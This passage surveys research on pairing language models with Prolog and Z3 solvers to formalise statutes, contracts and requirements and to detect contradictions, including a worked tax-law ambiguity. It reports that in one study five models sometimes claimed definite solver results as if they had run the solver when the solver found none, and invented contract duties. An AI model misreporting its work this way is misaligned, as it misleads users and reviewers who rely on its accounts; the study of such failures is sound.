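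More cautiously, people can write the statutes in Prolog once and have the model translate only the facts of each case. *Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) compared such combined systems with models working alone on the same tax cases. The researchers suspected that the models had seen the published cases in training, so they changed numbers in the rules and cases and recalculated the answers in Prolog. The models alone were less stable under these changes than the combined systems. But the combined systems had a large advantage, because their statutes were the same program that produced the correct answers. The result is encouraging for a tax office that already has a reliable program, but it doesn't show whether a model could write one.

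### Contradictory premises without a solver

Language models can also search the original text for conflicts, without translating it first. *CLASH* (2026) reports five real contradictions found this way in a university's policies and a federal personnel manual. More than one model flagged each contradiction, and people then confirmed it.

Other results are less reassuring. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026), each combination of model and prompt reported about 31 contradictions on average in ten privacy policies, but no genuine contradiction appeared in every combination's results. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) reports a test in which two models had to name any existing programming rules that conflicted with a new one. In all five attempts, both models missed a conflict between a rule about preserving data types and one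 about invalid input, which had no words in common. Of eleven conflicts that the researchers constructed, one model found nine and the other five. Models are therefore useful for suggesting conflicts to investigate, but a rule base may still contain conflicts when a model finds none.

Language models can also draw the wrong conclusions when their premises contradict each other. In *Conflict-Aware Fusion*, Bao, Fu and Witbrock (2025) gave models short sets of facts and rules, followed by yes/no questions. One version of each problem included a fact that contradicted the others. Three small models scored 100% on the ordinary problems and 0% on the contradictory ones, where GPT-4o scored 56%. Given "A", "if A then B" and "not B", GPT-4o often identified the inconsistency but still concluded B. Bao and colleagues call this "logic inertia".

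The scores depend heavily on how the test defines a correct answer. Reasoning must halt when the premises contain a contradiction, and the correct answer to every question is then False. Suppose two registers disagree about Kim's age and a third fact makes Ada liable for tax. A model that answers that Ada owes tax gets the question wrong, although Kim's age has no bearing on her tax. For the small models, one wrong answer also fails the whole problem, so a model can score 0% even if some of its answers were reasonable.

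The halting rule prevents explosion, but it gives "False" two meanings. If a robot asks whether it must call a doctor and gets "False", it can't tell whether it has no duty or its premises are contradictory. A separate answer for contradictory premises would be safer, and the robot could then ask for help.

Bao and colleagues trained models to follow the rule in four stages:

1. The model learns to check the facts before it draws conclusions.
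2. It learns to prefer halting at a contradiction over carrying on.
3. It learns to give the same answer when someone rewrites a rule in a logically equivalent form.
4. It earns a reward when its answer matches that of a symbolic reasoning program.

The third stage was necessary because accuracy had dropped to about 33% on some rewritten rules. It also made the model less sensitive to changes that should alter the answer, and the fourth stage corrected this. Two models then scored 100% on the main tests, which were all built from one template. When premises are already written as formal rules, running the symbolic program and using its answer would be simpler.

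### Which translation errors can a check catch?

The software has to run the solver itself, because a model's claims about what a solver would return are unreliable. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) had five models translate clauses from confidentiality agreements into logic and decide whether a given statement followed from them, contradicted them, or neither. They then ran the Z3 solver on the translations. All five models sometimes reported a definite result, as if they had run the solver, when Z3 returned "neither". The rates ranged from 15.3% to 52.5%.

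The translations also contained rules that were not in the contracts. One clause required each party to return materials on request, but a model added permissions and further duties. A false conflict can arise when an invented duty clashes with a real clause, or when the model leaves out an exception. A consistency check will report the conflict, but a person has to compare the rules with the text to see that the contract doesn't contain it.

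#### A tax conflict that disappeared

A translation can also hide a real conflict. Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency*, worked on section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code, which exempts from tax some of the profit people make when they sell their home. A married couple who meet all the conditions can exclude $500,000. Otherwise, each spouse has a separate limit of up to $250,000. If a couple sells early, for example because of a new job, the law reduces one of these limits, "whichever is applicable", but doesn't make clear which one.

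Suppose the husband meets every condition, but the wife has lived in the house for only 12 of the required 24 months. The two readings give different results:

- Separate limits: $250,000 + ($250,000 × 12/24) = $375,000
- Joint limit: $500,000 × 12/24 = $250,000

GPT-4o's Prolog version contained only the first reading, so it gave one figure for each couple and could not show when the two readings gave different results. Yadamsuren and colleagues used GPT-5 to compare the program with formal models that the legal scholar Sarah Lawsky had built, and then added the second reading. In one series of tests, they varied the time since one spouse had last used the exemption. The two readings gave different results from 1 to 23 months and the same result from 24 months onwards.

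The finished program found new examples of the conflict by itself, but only after people who knew about the conflict had made sure the program contained both readings of the ambiguous phrase. The paper describes this as detecting inconsistencies autonomously. GPT-4o, working from the text, found the conflict with one of three prompts, the one that quoted the phrase. Tax regulations have since adopted the separate limits, so a program that covered only the statute would report a conflict that the regulations have settled.

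*Neuro-Symbolic Compliance* (2026) describes a procedure that could make such losses routine. If the solver finds a contradiction among the encoded statutes, the system revises the encoding until it is consistent. This makes sense when the translation is wrong, but when the statutes themselves conflict, it removes the evidence of the conflict. It would be better to stop and show the conflicting provisions to a lawyer.

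#### What is left for a human reader

| Error | What a consistency check reports | How a person can find it |
|---|---|---|
| A false conflict | a conflict | compare the rules involved with the text |
| A real conflict smoothed over | nothing | look for other readings of the text |
| One act under two names | nothing | go through the list of names |
| A consistent rule that misstates the law | nothing | try cases with known answers |

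Dovier and colleagues point out that s(CASP) may return an answer even when the program has no answer set, so a successful query doesn't prove that the program is consistent either.

Software can make some of this reading easier. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes a system in which a language model translates each requirement several times and a solver tests whether the versions are equivalent. If they keep differing, the text probably has more than one plausible reading, and the solver can produce a case where the versions give different results. This could have exposed the problem in section 121 if at least one version had used the joint limit. If every version uses the same reading, the solver finds no difference and the conflict goes undetected.

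*Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) has a language model identify who may do what in a traffic rule, then describe the scene in plain language before writing Prolog. A lawyer can check the description without knowing Prolog, but someone still has to confirm that the code matches it.

Wang and colleagues propose using the solver to find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change its verdict, and asking a lawyer only about those. For example, a contract covers information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed". Most people would take this to include speech, but the solver needs an explicit assumption that speech is a form of disclosure. A lawyer could approve that assumption in seconds, but others will be harder to judge. When two annotators labelled the contract examples by strict logical rules, they disagreed on 19% of them, mostly about whether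 a statement followed from the text or needed an extra assumption.
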